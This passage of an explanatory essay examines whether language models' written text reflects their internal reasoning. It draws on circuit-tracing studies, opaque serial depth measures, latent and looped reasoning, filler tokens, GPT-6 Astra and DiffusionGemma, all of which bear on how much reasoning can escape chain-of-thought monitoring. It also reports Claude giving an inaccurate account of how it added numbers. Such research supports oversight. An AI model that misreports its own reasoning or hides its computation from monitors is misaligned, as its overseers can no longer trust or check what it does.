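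GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. It got 19.5% of the sums wrong, and when its wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark ruled out forgotten carries as the explanation for the low answers, because sums whose last digits require a carry were no more common among these answers than among the other mistakes. The fault seems to arise when the model converts its result into a token, a step that is also slightly biased toward smaller numbers.

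If a model relies on a bag of rules, it should fail when the rules that apply to a problem give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but they raised the correct answer's score only slightly less, which fits the prediction. A model that relies on rules could also miss by 10 if its rules about last digits were stronger than its rules about size, so GPT-J's mistakes don't show whether it uses rotation or rules.

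GPT-J's answers alone could have revealed something about its method, though finding the circles required access to its activations. A single answer of 85 looks exactly like a forgotten carry, but a few thousand answers would show that forgotten carries don't explain which sums the model gets wrong in this way.

In these experiments the whole answer fits into one token. With longer numbers the order of writing matters, because column addition starts at the right and a model writes from the left. 4,445 + 5,554 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the numbers being added. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes models' difficulty with large sums, and with sums of many numbers, to this conflict in direction.

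When a model writes 10,000 without showing any working, a reader can infer that it took the final digits into account before writing the first one, unless it had memorised the answer. Finished text rarely gives this kind of evidence about the order of a calculation. The reader still can't tell which method the model used, because carrying digits and making a good estimate of the whole sum could both produce the same answer.

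### Choosing the rhyme before the line

A model writing rhyming poetry has a reason to plan the last word of a line before it writes the rest. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

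Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit". The "rabbit" features helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the original line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In this poem, changing the planned word had an effect only when the change was made at the line break.

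The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, even when the word spoiled the rhyme. One poem began with moonlight, which then lit the path of "a lone white rabbit". In another, the inserted "rabbit" led to "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

These experiments give strong evidence of planning because the change affected the words before the rhyme. A speaker who says "cuff of coffee" has a sound ready two words early, while Claude had "rabbit" ready six words early and chose some of the words in between to suit it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned words for which the transcoder had no features.

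In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, a family of openly available models. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it.

On couplets, the Qwen models mostly met only the first condition. The largest one tested, with 14 billion weights, rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But when the researchers removed the last word of each new line, the remaining words made the new rhyme almost no easier to reach than the original line did.

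These models usually begin the second line without having planned a particular word to end it. Near the end of the line, features that represent the approaching line ending cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it needs for the rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared more than ten models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes, simple programs that read information out of activations. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than one at the first word of the new line. In ordinary prose, probes trained to predict the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

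The researchers then copied activations from a couplet with one rhyme into a couplet with another. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in any other model tested, even Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line. Information about the rhyme was present at the line break, but the models didn't use it there, so a successful probe is weak evidence of a plan.

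The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of couplets, with 20 attempts for each, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, so their result doesn't show whether Gemma adapts the middle of the line as Claude does. Planning increased with size in the Qwen models, and the strongest models of 2026 may well plan more than any of these, though the Llama result suggests that size alone isn't enough.

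A reader could not tell from a finished couplet whether the model had planned the rhyme. A model that wrote "like a starving rabbit" might have chosen "rabbit" first and built the line towards it, or it might have written "like a starving" and then picked an animal that rhymed with "grab it".

Grammar sometimes provides better clues about whether a model plans ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The model must write "a" or "an" before the noun. Qwen-3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, so the planned noun was influencing the article.

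Smaller models also wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it when choosing the verb. Like a slip of the tongue, this mistake lets a reader infer something about when the information became available. But it only helps with information needed one word ahead, and a model that always gets its grammar right doesn't make such mistakes.

### From Dallas to Austin

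Some questions require a fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have first identified the state as Texas, or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found two routes from Dallas to "Austin" in the same forward pass. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The other connects Dallas to Austin directly. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

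The best evidence for a real intermediate step comes from changing the state. The researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland. The question still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, but a model that looks up the capital of whichever state is represented should give it. Some replacements that weren't US states had to be applied more strongly, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into the rest of the calculation.

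Researchers had looked for such steps before. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the unstated step is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) measures how strongly the activations at the end of a description like "the performer of Imagine" already favour the name of the person described. A high score means the model has retrieved the name, but it may not use the name to find the spouse.

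*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) follows the two steps through the layers of one model. By layer 5, the activations strongly favour the missing link, and the search for the final answer follows. According to Hanna and Ameisen, researchers have also found similar-looking circuits for this kind of question in Gemma-2 2B, a far smaller model than Claude. Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since published joint replications and extensions of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia.

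Models often fail at the same kind of task when they learned the two facts separately. In an example from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in Showing. The model may then fail to say directly where Russ's spouse was born, but succeed if it can write out its reasoning.

The paper offers a speculative explanation that fits the failures. The model learned to produce "Hay" as an answer when it learned the first fact, and to start from "Hay" as part of a question when it learned the second. The activations that lead it to write the name may be unsuitable for looking up facts about the person. Once the model has written "Hay", the name becomes part of its input, and it can retrieve the second fact in the usual way.

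A model can take an intermediate step without writing it down, but it doesn't reliably do so even when it knows both facts. The answer "Austin" doesn't show whether the model combined two facts or recalled a memorised answer, and in Claude's case both contributed. A reader who can choose the questions could learn more by teaching a model invented facts, since it can't have memorised the combination. If it then answers correctly without written reasoning, it must be combining the facts internally. How many more steps a model can take without writing them down depends on the problem and the model.

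### People take shortcuts and misreport them too

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many cases in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, much as an observer would.

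Claude's story about carrying the one fits that description well, because any observer would have given the same explanation. The shoppers also gave false explanations, so a false explanation is poor evidence that a mind is unlike ours.

Claude's error may still differ from the human errors Nisbett and Wilson described. They wrote about the processes of thought, and they accepted that people know many of its results. Someone who works out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1 can usually say so, because she had 96 in mind for a moment, but she probably can't say how she knows that 6 and 9 make 15. Claude reported a particular intermediate result, the carried 1, and the tracing found nothing that corresponds to it. The tracing is incomplete, so it could have missed a weak carrying step.

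The objection also applies in part to the method, since people estimate sums and check last digits too, and both they and Claude use the single-digit addition table. People don't report anything obviously like adding angles on several circles at once, but by Nisbett and Wilson's argument they might not know if they did. A fair comparison would have to test people and models on the same sums, with too little time to write out the steps, and compare their mistakes as well as their explanations.

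## How much reasoning has to be written down

Claude reached both 95 and "Austin" without writing any intermediate steps, so a model can do some reasoning in one forward pass. The fixed number of layers limits how much. Suppose a calculation takes 200 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and each layer can carry out one step. A model with 60 layers then needs four passes and writes three intermediate results in the text.

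This limit is the best reason to expect a model's text to reflect its reasoning. Training could make a model write out steps it doesn't need, but a long enough serial calculation has to pass through the text in some form. How long that is depends on the problem and the network's design.

### Adding numbers and shuffling cups

Some calculations look long but need few serial steps. A person with a pencil adds 1,024 numbers in 1,023 successive additions. A network can add all 512 pairs at the same time, then pair and add the 512 results, and so on, reaching the total after ten rounds. Doubling the list adds one round.

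Suppose five cups stand in a row and a player receives a list of instructions for rearranging them. The player applies each instruction to the arrangement left by the earlier ones. Unlike the numbers in a sum, the instructions usually can't be reordered without changing where the cups end up.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer can do without writing out intermediate steps. If it has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with limited precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, and each gate can test whether most of its inputs are 1, however many it has. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) builds on this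 result.

At fixed depth, such voting gates can add a list of any length, but theorists believe they can't keep track of the cups. The cups problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰, so if TC⁰ included it, the two classes would be the same. Most theorists think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail. Two successive rearrangements of the cups amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine the instructions in pairs and reduce 64 of them to one in six rounds. A model with 60 layers may have enough layers for that and for much longer lists. Other problems have no known shortcut like this, such as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. Under widely held conjectures,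 the number of serial steps such planning needs grows faster than the number of rounds in the cups example.

A short chain of thought adds little to what a model can compute. Xu and Sato use a result by Li and colleagues, which shows that a model still can't go beyond TC⁰ if the length of its chain grows only like the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, that would be about ten tokens. If each token were one of two words, there would be 1,024 possible chains of ten, and a wide, shallow circuit could examine all of them at once and pick the one the model would have written. Writing gets a model beyond TC⁰ only when the chain is too long for such a circuit to check every possibility.

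### Dots in place of reasoning

In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested whether extra tokens help even when they mean nothing. They trained small transformers to write a row of dots in place of reasoning steps. The dots helped only on problems that a network can split up and solve in parallel.

A dot is the same whatever the model has calculated, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. But the network still runs all its layers at each dot, and later positions can use the resulting activations through attention. A hundred dots therefore give each layer a hundred more positions to compute at, without adding any layers.

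Recent models can use filler without special training on the task. The LessWrong post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought) describes a test on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The researchers put the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on after the question and had the model answer immediately. On competition mathematics, its accuracy, corrected for guessing, was 77.1% without filler. It rose by 9.5 percentage points with 100 numbers and by 12.4 with 500, and 1,000 numbers brought no further gain.

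On a task called Hash, which the researchers class as needing serial reasoning, filler raised the score by at most 4.5 points from a base of 20.4%. That fits the earlier finding about dots, though the tasks also differ in other ways. But on a set of numerical questions about scheming, ten filler numbers lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

A count from 1 to 500 improved the answers, even though a reader would learn nothing about the mathematics from it. So the length of a text is a poor guide to how much of the reasoning it contains.

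### The longest path without a readable step

Counting layers is a rough way to measure how much a model can do between tokens, because some layers do more than others. Attention over a long text, for instance, has to add up one number for every earlier token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead break each operation down into gates that take at most two inputs. They define a model's opaque serial depth as the number of gates on the longest path that doesn't pass through a human-readable step. In an ordinary language model, the readable steps are the tokens.

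An artificial neuron might multiply four inputs by four weights, add the products and replace a negative total with zero. The four multiplications happen together and count as one step. Adding the four products in pairs takes two steps, and the replacement takes one, so the neuron has a depth of 4.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and some are deeper than they need to be. The definition therefore uses the shallowest one whose size stays within a generous limit. Without that limit, any network would count as shallow, because an enormous table of every possible input and its answer could compute the same function. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so the published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated them by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google.

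| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

These figures are for the longest text each model accepts, but length has little effect on them. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At 32,768 tokens the logarithm is 15, so length contributes only 120, and doubling the length would add 8.

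Depth doesn't depend on size alone. The largest Gemma model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only about 2.6 times the depth. An automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that has 91 billion weights but uses about 11 billion for each token. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses all its weights for every token.

The design of the network can make a far bigger difference. Suppose a model has 60 layers and processes 1,000 tokens, and we measure a path's length by counting only whole layers and moves from one token to the next. In an ordinary transformer, an unreadable path can pass through the layers once before it reaches a token. In a recurrent network, which passes its state from token to token, the path can also move through all 1,000 positions. If the last layer's output goes straight back into the first, the path can pass through all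 60 layers at every position.

| Design | Longest unreadable path |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 |
| Transformer that runs all its layers four times per token | 240 |
| Recurrent network | about 1,060 |
| Model that feeds its last layer into its first for 1,000 steps | 60,000 |

A model that stores activations in permanent memory and later processes them again has no such limit, because each time it can continue the earlier calculation.

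### Deciding what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points in the computation count as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to judgement. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at a given point, or whether training pushed that content to resemble human writing.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turn the idea about training into a rule. They wanted a standard that a company could apply before training a model. The rule counts a point as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, which can include code and images. Later training must not add symbols that people can't understand, or deliberately teach the model to use its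 words as a code for something else. Later training also must not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous quantities, by passing corrections back through them from later layers.

For Gemma 3 1B they arrive at a bound of 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same model. The main reason is that their gates can do more. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can multiply two activations by fixed weights and add the results. With this accounting, 22 of the model's layers cost at most 73 steps each, four layers that attend to the whole text cost 79 each, and producing the token costs 32:

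22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Both bounds are valid, but comparing models makes sense only when someone has applied the same rules to each. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of the list of numbers at each position, and S the number of tokens in the text. The brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, while doubling the length of the text would add only 60.

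By this measure, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that scaling up the usual design would double the depth only every three to four years. Companies have instead given their models more serial computation by letting them write more.

The Redwood measure counts a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary training has turned it into gibberish, because otherwise nobody could calculate the depth in advance. The measure also stays the same when a company trains a model to do several steps of reasoning in one pass, although the model then writes less. And it overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which repeats a small normalisation routine in each of its 61 layers. These repetitions add 12,200 steps, but each one handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly hide any reasoning.

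Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out a different gap in their own measure. A readable step is a snapshot of the computation and may not explain it. Text diffusion models can have low depth if their drafts count as readable, even though a series of drafts need not set out an argument. (DiffusionGemma also carries unreadable activations between drafts, which makes it deep on the Redwood measure.)

Both measures describe a network's capacity, and a model may use only part of it. A network with low depth can also still do short calculations without writing them down. Claude's two ways of working towards 95 fitted easily into one pass, but its written explanation described a different method.

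### Reasoning in activations

A model can avoid the limit without writing if it feeds its output back in as input in a form other than a token. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues, working with Meta, built such a model, called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

When Coconut reasons, it uses the list of numbers from its last layer as the input at the next position instead of choosing a token. It repeats this for as many steps as the designers allow, then goes back to producing tokens to write its answer.

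A model's activations at one position have room for much more information than a token does. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token carries at most 18 bits. Its activations at one position are 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. That is 1,024 times as much, though a model may not be able to use most of that capacity.

A continuous state could be used to keep several lines of reasoning going at once. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues showed mathematically in 2025 that such a state can explore many routes through a graph simultaneously. For example, the graph could represent a town with six squares and one-way streets from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E and E to F. The question is whether a driver who starts at A can reach F.

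A model that reasons in words might write that it goes from A to B and from B to D, where the road ends. It would then go back and try C, E and F. A continuous state can instead hold one number for each square and set it to 1 when a route reaches that square. Each step follows every open street at once:

| Step | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
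| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The state reaches F after three steps without ever choosing between B and C. This saves few steps in a small town, and a writer who tried C first would also need only three. But if every square led to two new ones, a search ten streets deep would cover 2,046 squares. A written search might have to name most of them, while the continuous state would need only ten steps.

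If someone then asked the model for directions, it could write "A, C, E, F". A reader couldn't tell from these directions that the model had also followed the road to D. Banks had a similar problem with the heptapods, whose finished sentences didn't show the order in which they had planned them.

### When written reasoning needs more steps

Xu and Sato generalise the comparison by representing a problem as a graph, in which each node is a small calculation and each arrow carries a result to the next one. A written chain of thought can work through the graph node by node, so the number of steps depends on the number of nodes. Latent reasoning can work out all the nodes on the same level together, so the number of steps depends only on the number of levels. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions on three levels, which means about seven written steps or three latent ones. However,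 latent reasoning needs a network large enough to do all the calculations on a level at once.

They also trained small models on four tasks and compared written reasoning with a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. The percentages are the share of correct answers.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
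| Finding whether a route exists | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Counting edits between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The task of combining rearrangements is a version of the cups problem. With four loops, the model did no better than guessing among the 120 possible arrangements of five cups, but with six loops it was always right. Combining 64 instructions in pairs takes exactly six rounds, so the model may have found that method, though its accuracy alone doesn't prove it.

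One loop takes more computation than one written token, because a looped model recalculates the whole sequence each time. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still comparable on modern hardware. They also taught the models that write out their steps to follow step-by-step algorithms, and a more compact way of writing might have needed fewer steps. The results show that, in small models trained for each task, a loop can replace many written steps on tasks that suit parallel work.

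Written reasoning has an advantage of its own because it can use random sampling. A person can estimate how many of a huge number of combinations satisfy a rule by drawing some at random and checking what fraction pass. A chain of thought can do the same because the program draws each token at random. Latent reasoning, as Xu and Sato define it, involves no randomness until the model produces an output token. Assuming a standard conjecture about randomised algorithms, they prove that written reasoning can therefore approximate some counts that latent reasoning can't.

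The models' answers also differed. When asked to colour a graph at random so that no two connected points shared a colour, the looped model repeatedly produced a smaller set of valid colourings, while the writing model came closer to choosing evenly among all of them. Someone with access only to the answers could detect this by asking the same question many times. But lack of variety has many other causes, so it would be weak evidence of latent reasoning in a model whose design is unknown.

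### One path usually wins

Mathematics shows what a continuous state could hold, but existing models may not use it that way. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called soft thinking on three models with 32 billion weights each. When a model gives "stay" a probability of 0.6 and "be" 0.4, the program mixes the lists of numbers representing the two words in those proportions and feeds the mixture back in, instead of choosing one word. This mixture, called a soft token, should let both continuations proceed together.

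In practice, the more likely word largely determined what the model predicted next. Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million steps from one of the models as it worked on competition mathematics. For each step, they compared the model's prediction after the soft token with its predictions after each word alone. The prediction after the soft token was usually almost the same as the one after the more likely word, and often almost completely different from the one after the less likely word.

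They then mixed pairs of words with different meanings, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and looked at the intermediate layers. Signs of both continuations grew over the first two or three layers. After that, signs of the more likely one strengthened towards the end of the network, while signs of the other faded. The models apparently start computing both continuations and drop one before the forward pass ends.

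Soft thinking also gave worse answers overall. Across eight benchmarks, a version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 72.1% with soft tokens and 78.5% with ordinary sampling. It scored 71.6% when it always chose the most likely word, which suggests that soft tokens made it do much the same thing. Adding controlled randomness to the mixture raised the scores above those from ordinary written reasoning.

These models had been trained to read single words, not mixtures, so the experiment doesn't contradict the proof about graphs, which concerns what a suitable network can do. It shows that a continuous channel alone doesn't make a model consider several arguments at once. The finding is also compatible with Claude's two simultaneous calculations for 36 + 59, because both led to the same next word, while Wu and colleagues tested competing continuations of the text.

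### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes the report to an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". If the report is right, Astra runs some of its layers more than once before producing each token and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

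Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the model OpenAI released in 2023. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reasoning models that write a long chain of thought before they respond, and its training section doesn't mention recurrence.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, presents the looped design as fact and credits The Information with discovering it. He also writes that researchers at OpenAI said the company had limited its use of the technique. That would nearly confirm the design, but the statements he quotes from Pachocki don't mention loops. It is therefore likely but unconfirmed that Astra uses a looped design.

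A looped transformer can write a chain of thought, running several loops for each token without writing down the result of each loop. Kahn's general description of these models could also mislead, because he writes that their only output in natural language is the final answer.

A looped model can have about the same depth as an ordinary one. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, a company could replace 120 ordinary layers with 60 layers that run twice. Looping matters more because it makes depth easy to increase further, since extra loops don't require more weights. In one variant, later tokens can also use activations from earlier tokens' final loop in their own first loop. The unreadable path then grows with the length of the text, as it does in Coconut. Pachocki's figure would rule this out for Astra if his definition of depth includes such paths.

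His comparison with GPT-4 is hard to interpret because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, and the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100 units and Astra's immediate predecessor had 70, Astra could reach 200, almost three times its predecessor's depth. Sheffield and colleagues consider a twofold or threefold increase possible. Even a threefold increase would be far smaller than the effect of a thousand latent steps, so the statement, if accurate, is good evidence that Astra doesn't do long stretches of reasoning entirely in activations.

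### What Astra can solve without writing

A model's depth limits the number of serial steps but doesn't determine how well the model uses them, so researchers also test what models can solve when they have to answer immediately. They express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. These figures are based on 31 sets of problems with one-token answers. Six other sets required longer answers, and Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37. With so many perfect or nearly perfect scores, the researchers couldn't tell where its success would drop off. The curve they fitted to the short-answer results gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit.

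They then added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead left out the sets on which Astra's score barely varied, the estimate was 9 minutes.

A commenter on the post objected that the upper limit of an hour comes mostly from the assumption of total failure, and that Astra might well solve some problems that take people two to four hours. He would conclude only that Astra's horizon, if it has a well-defined one, is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers agree that they need longer problems. Their estimate for 80% reliability depends much less on the imaginary sets, and is about 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with them.

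*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Mathematics problems often circulate with their solutions, and a model that has memorized an answer from its training text will seem to have worked it out. Such contamination would make the estimated horizon too long.

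The time a person needs for a task also doesn't measure how many serial steps it takes. A person may spend 15 minutes checking many cases that a model can check in parallel, or recalling facts that the model retrieves immediately. Among the 16 sets that gave usable separate estimates, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. It was shortest on KenKen, a number puzzle in which each entry restricts the others. Astra solved only 15% of those puzzles without writing out its reasoning.

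Yet Astra made no mistakes on a task where each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, even with ten lookups in a row. It can therefore work through ten dependent steps without writing them down. If it does write them out when allowed to, the steps may be correct and in the right order, but they don't show that Astra needed to write them to find the answer.

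## Text that is not written from first word to last

Diffusion language models, which draft many tokens at once and revise them together, are the closest existing equivalent to a heptapod composing a whole sentence. Google DeepMind released one called DiffusionGemma in June 2026, and anyone can download its weights.

DeepMind made it from an ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, by training the network further to predict the original tokens in passages where some had been replaced with random ones. Because the two models share a design and most of their training, researchers can compare them more fairly than two unrelated systems.

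### A block of text, round by round

DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens, as the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes. It starts by filling a "canvas" of 256 positions with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In each round, the network processes the whole canvas along with the user's prompt, then gives a probability to every possible token at every position. Attention runs in both directions, so the fifth position can use information from the two-hundredth.

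The program draws a candidate token at each position, keeps those the model is most confident in, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. For each position, it also passes on a mixture of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by probability, like the soft tokens that Wu and colleagues tested. If the model gives "rains" and "pours" similar probabilities, the canvas may contain a random word at that position, but the mixture carries both options into the next round. DiffusionGemma learned to use these mixtures in training, whereas Wu and colleagues' models had not been trained on them.

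Suppose a user asks about plans for wet weather and the canvas has only nine positions. In this invented run, the random tokens are in italics.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *moss* | *seven* | *the* | *ran* | *tax* | *blue* | *of* | *lid* | *north* |
| After round 1 | If | *pear* | *nine* | , | I | *oak* | *drum* | home | . |
| After round 2 | If | it | *cup* | , | I | 'll | stay | home | . |
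| After round 3 | If | it | rains | , | I | 'll | stay | home | . |

The model settled on "home" before it settled on "rains", but the user sees only the last row.

The program decides how many tokens to keep by measuring the model's uncertainty at each position as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability. It accepts positions from most to least certain and stops once the entropies of the accepted positions total more than 0.1. If the model gave one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01 at every position, each entropy would be 0.056 and the program would keep two tokens. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, it would keep 13.

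This caution is necessary because the program draws all the candidates separately. Suppose "stay home" and "go out" are the only options and are equally likely. If the program draws the two words independently, half the results will be "stay out" or "go home". *SetCommit* (2026) describes a related weakness in samplers that simply keep the highest-confidence tokens, because the tokens they keep can cluster in a short stretch where each word still depends on neighbours that are not yet settled.

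The program chooses again in every round which tokens to keep, so no token is final until the block is finished. It stops when the average uncertainty is very low and the most likely tokens are the same in two rounds in a row, or after 48 rounds. On average, a block takes about 12 rounds. The finished block then becomes fixed input for the next one, so the program still writes a long answer from left to right, one block at a time.

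### The order in which tokens settle

Google's launch announcement for DiffusionGemma compares the model to a printing press that stamps a whole block at once. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded the round in which the model first kept a token at each position in 600 answers to six kinds of prompt.

They scored the order on a scale from +1 (earlier words always settle first) to −1 (later words always settle first), with 0 meaning that position makes no difference. The invented sentence about rain scores −0.17. DiffusionGemma's average scores for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests were between 0.43 and 0.60. A model that worked strictly in order through chunks of 16 tokens would have scored at least 0.94 on the mathematics, code and open-ended prompts.

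DiffusionGemma tends to write from left to right, but it often writes nearby tokens out of order. For mathematics, the score was 0.59 when the researchers compared chunks of four tokens and 0.91 when they compared chunks of 64. The exception was JSON, which scored −0.04. The brackets and labels in this data format are largely predictable, so the model doesn't need to start at the beginning.

The program kept about 25 tokens per round on mathematics, and nobody can tell in which order the model arrived at tokens from the same round. It also reopened positions 4,524 times, and 380 of the 600 answers had at least one reopened position. Asaria and colleagues point out that tokens need not settle in the order in which the model reasons. A model could work out a conclusion early and still be unsure how to word it.

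### What passes between the rounds

The blended vectors could hide a lot of reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of opaque serial depth, the length of the longest unreadable path through a model's computation. If nobody can read the states between rounds, that path runs through all 48 rounds and is at most 608,016 steps long, 28.6 times the figure of 21,235 for the matching Gemma 4 model. If the states count as readable, the path covers only one round and the upper bound falls to 23,571 steps, 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

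The larger figure is a worst case, since the usual 12 to 16 rounds would give about a third of it. The calculator also counts a sorting step that only makes both programs run faster, so the exact ratios matter less than the gap between them, which depends entirely on whether a person can read the blends.

Engels and colleagues tested this by removing most of the information from them. In every round and at every position, they kept the probabilities of either the eight likeliest tokens or only those above 3%, and made all the others equal. The small differences among thousands of unlikely tokens could then no longer carry information. With either cutoff, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and graduate-level science.

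This experiment is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need a hidden code in the unlikely tokens, because it changed the computation and the scores stayed about the same. But the scores are averages, so the restricted model could still fail on particular problems.

The researchers also tested whether the remaining tokens would make sense to a reader. They ran the model on 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations and compared the tokens in each round with the finished text. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the tokens above 3% matched or closely resembled the final token at the same position or at one up to ten places away, and most were guesses at what the text would say.

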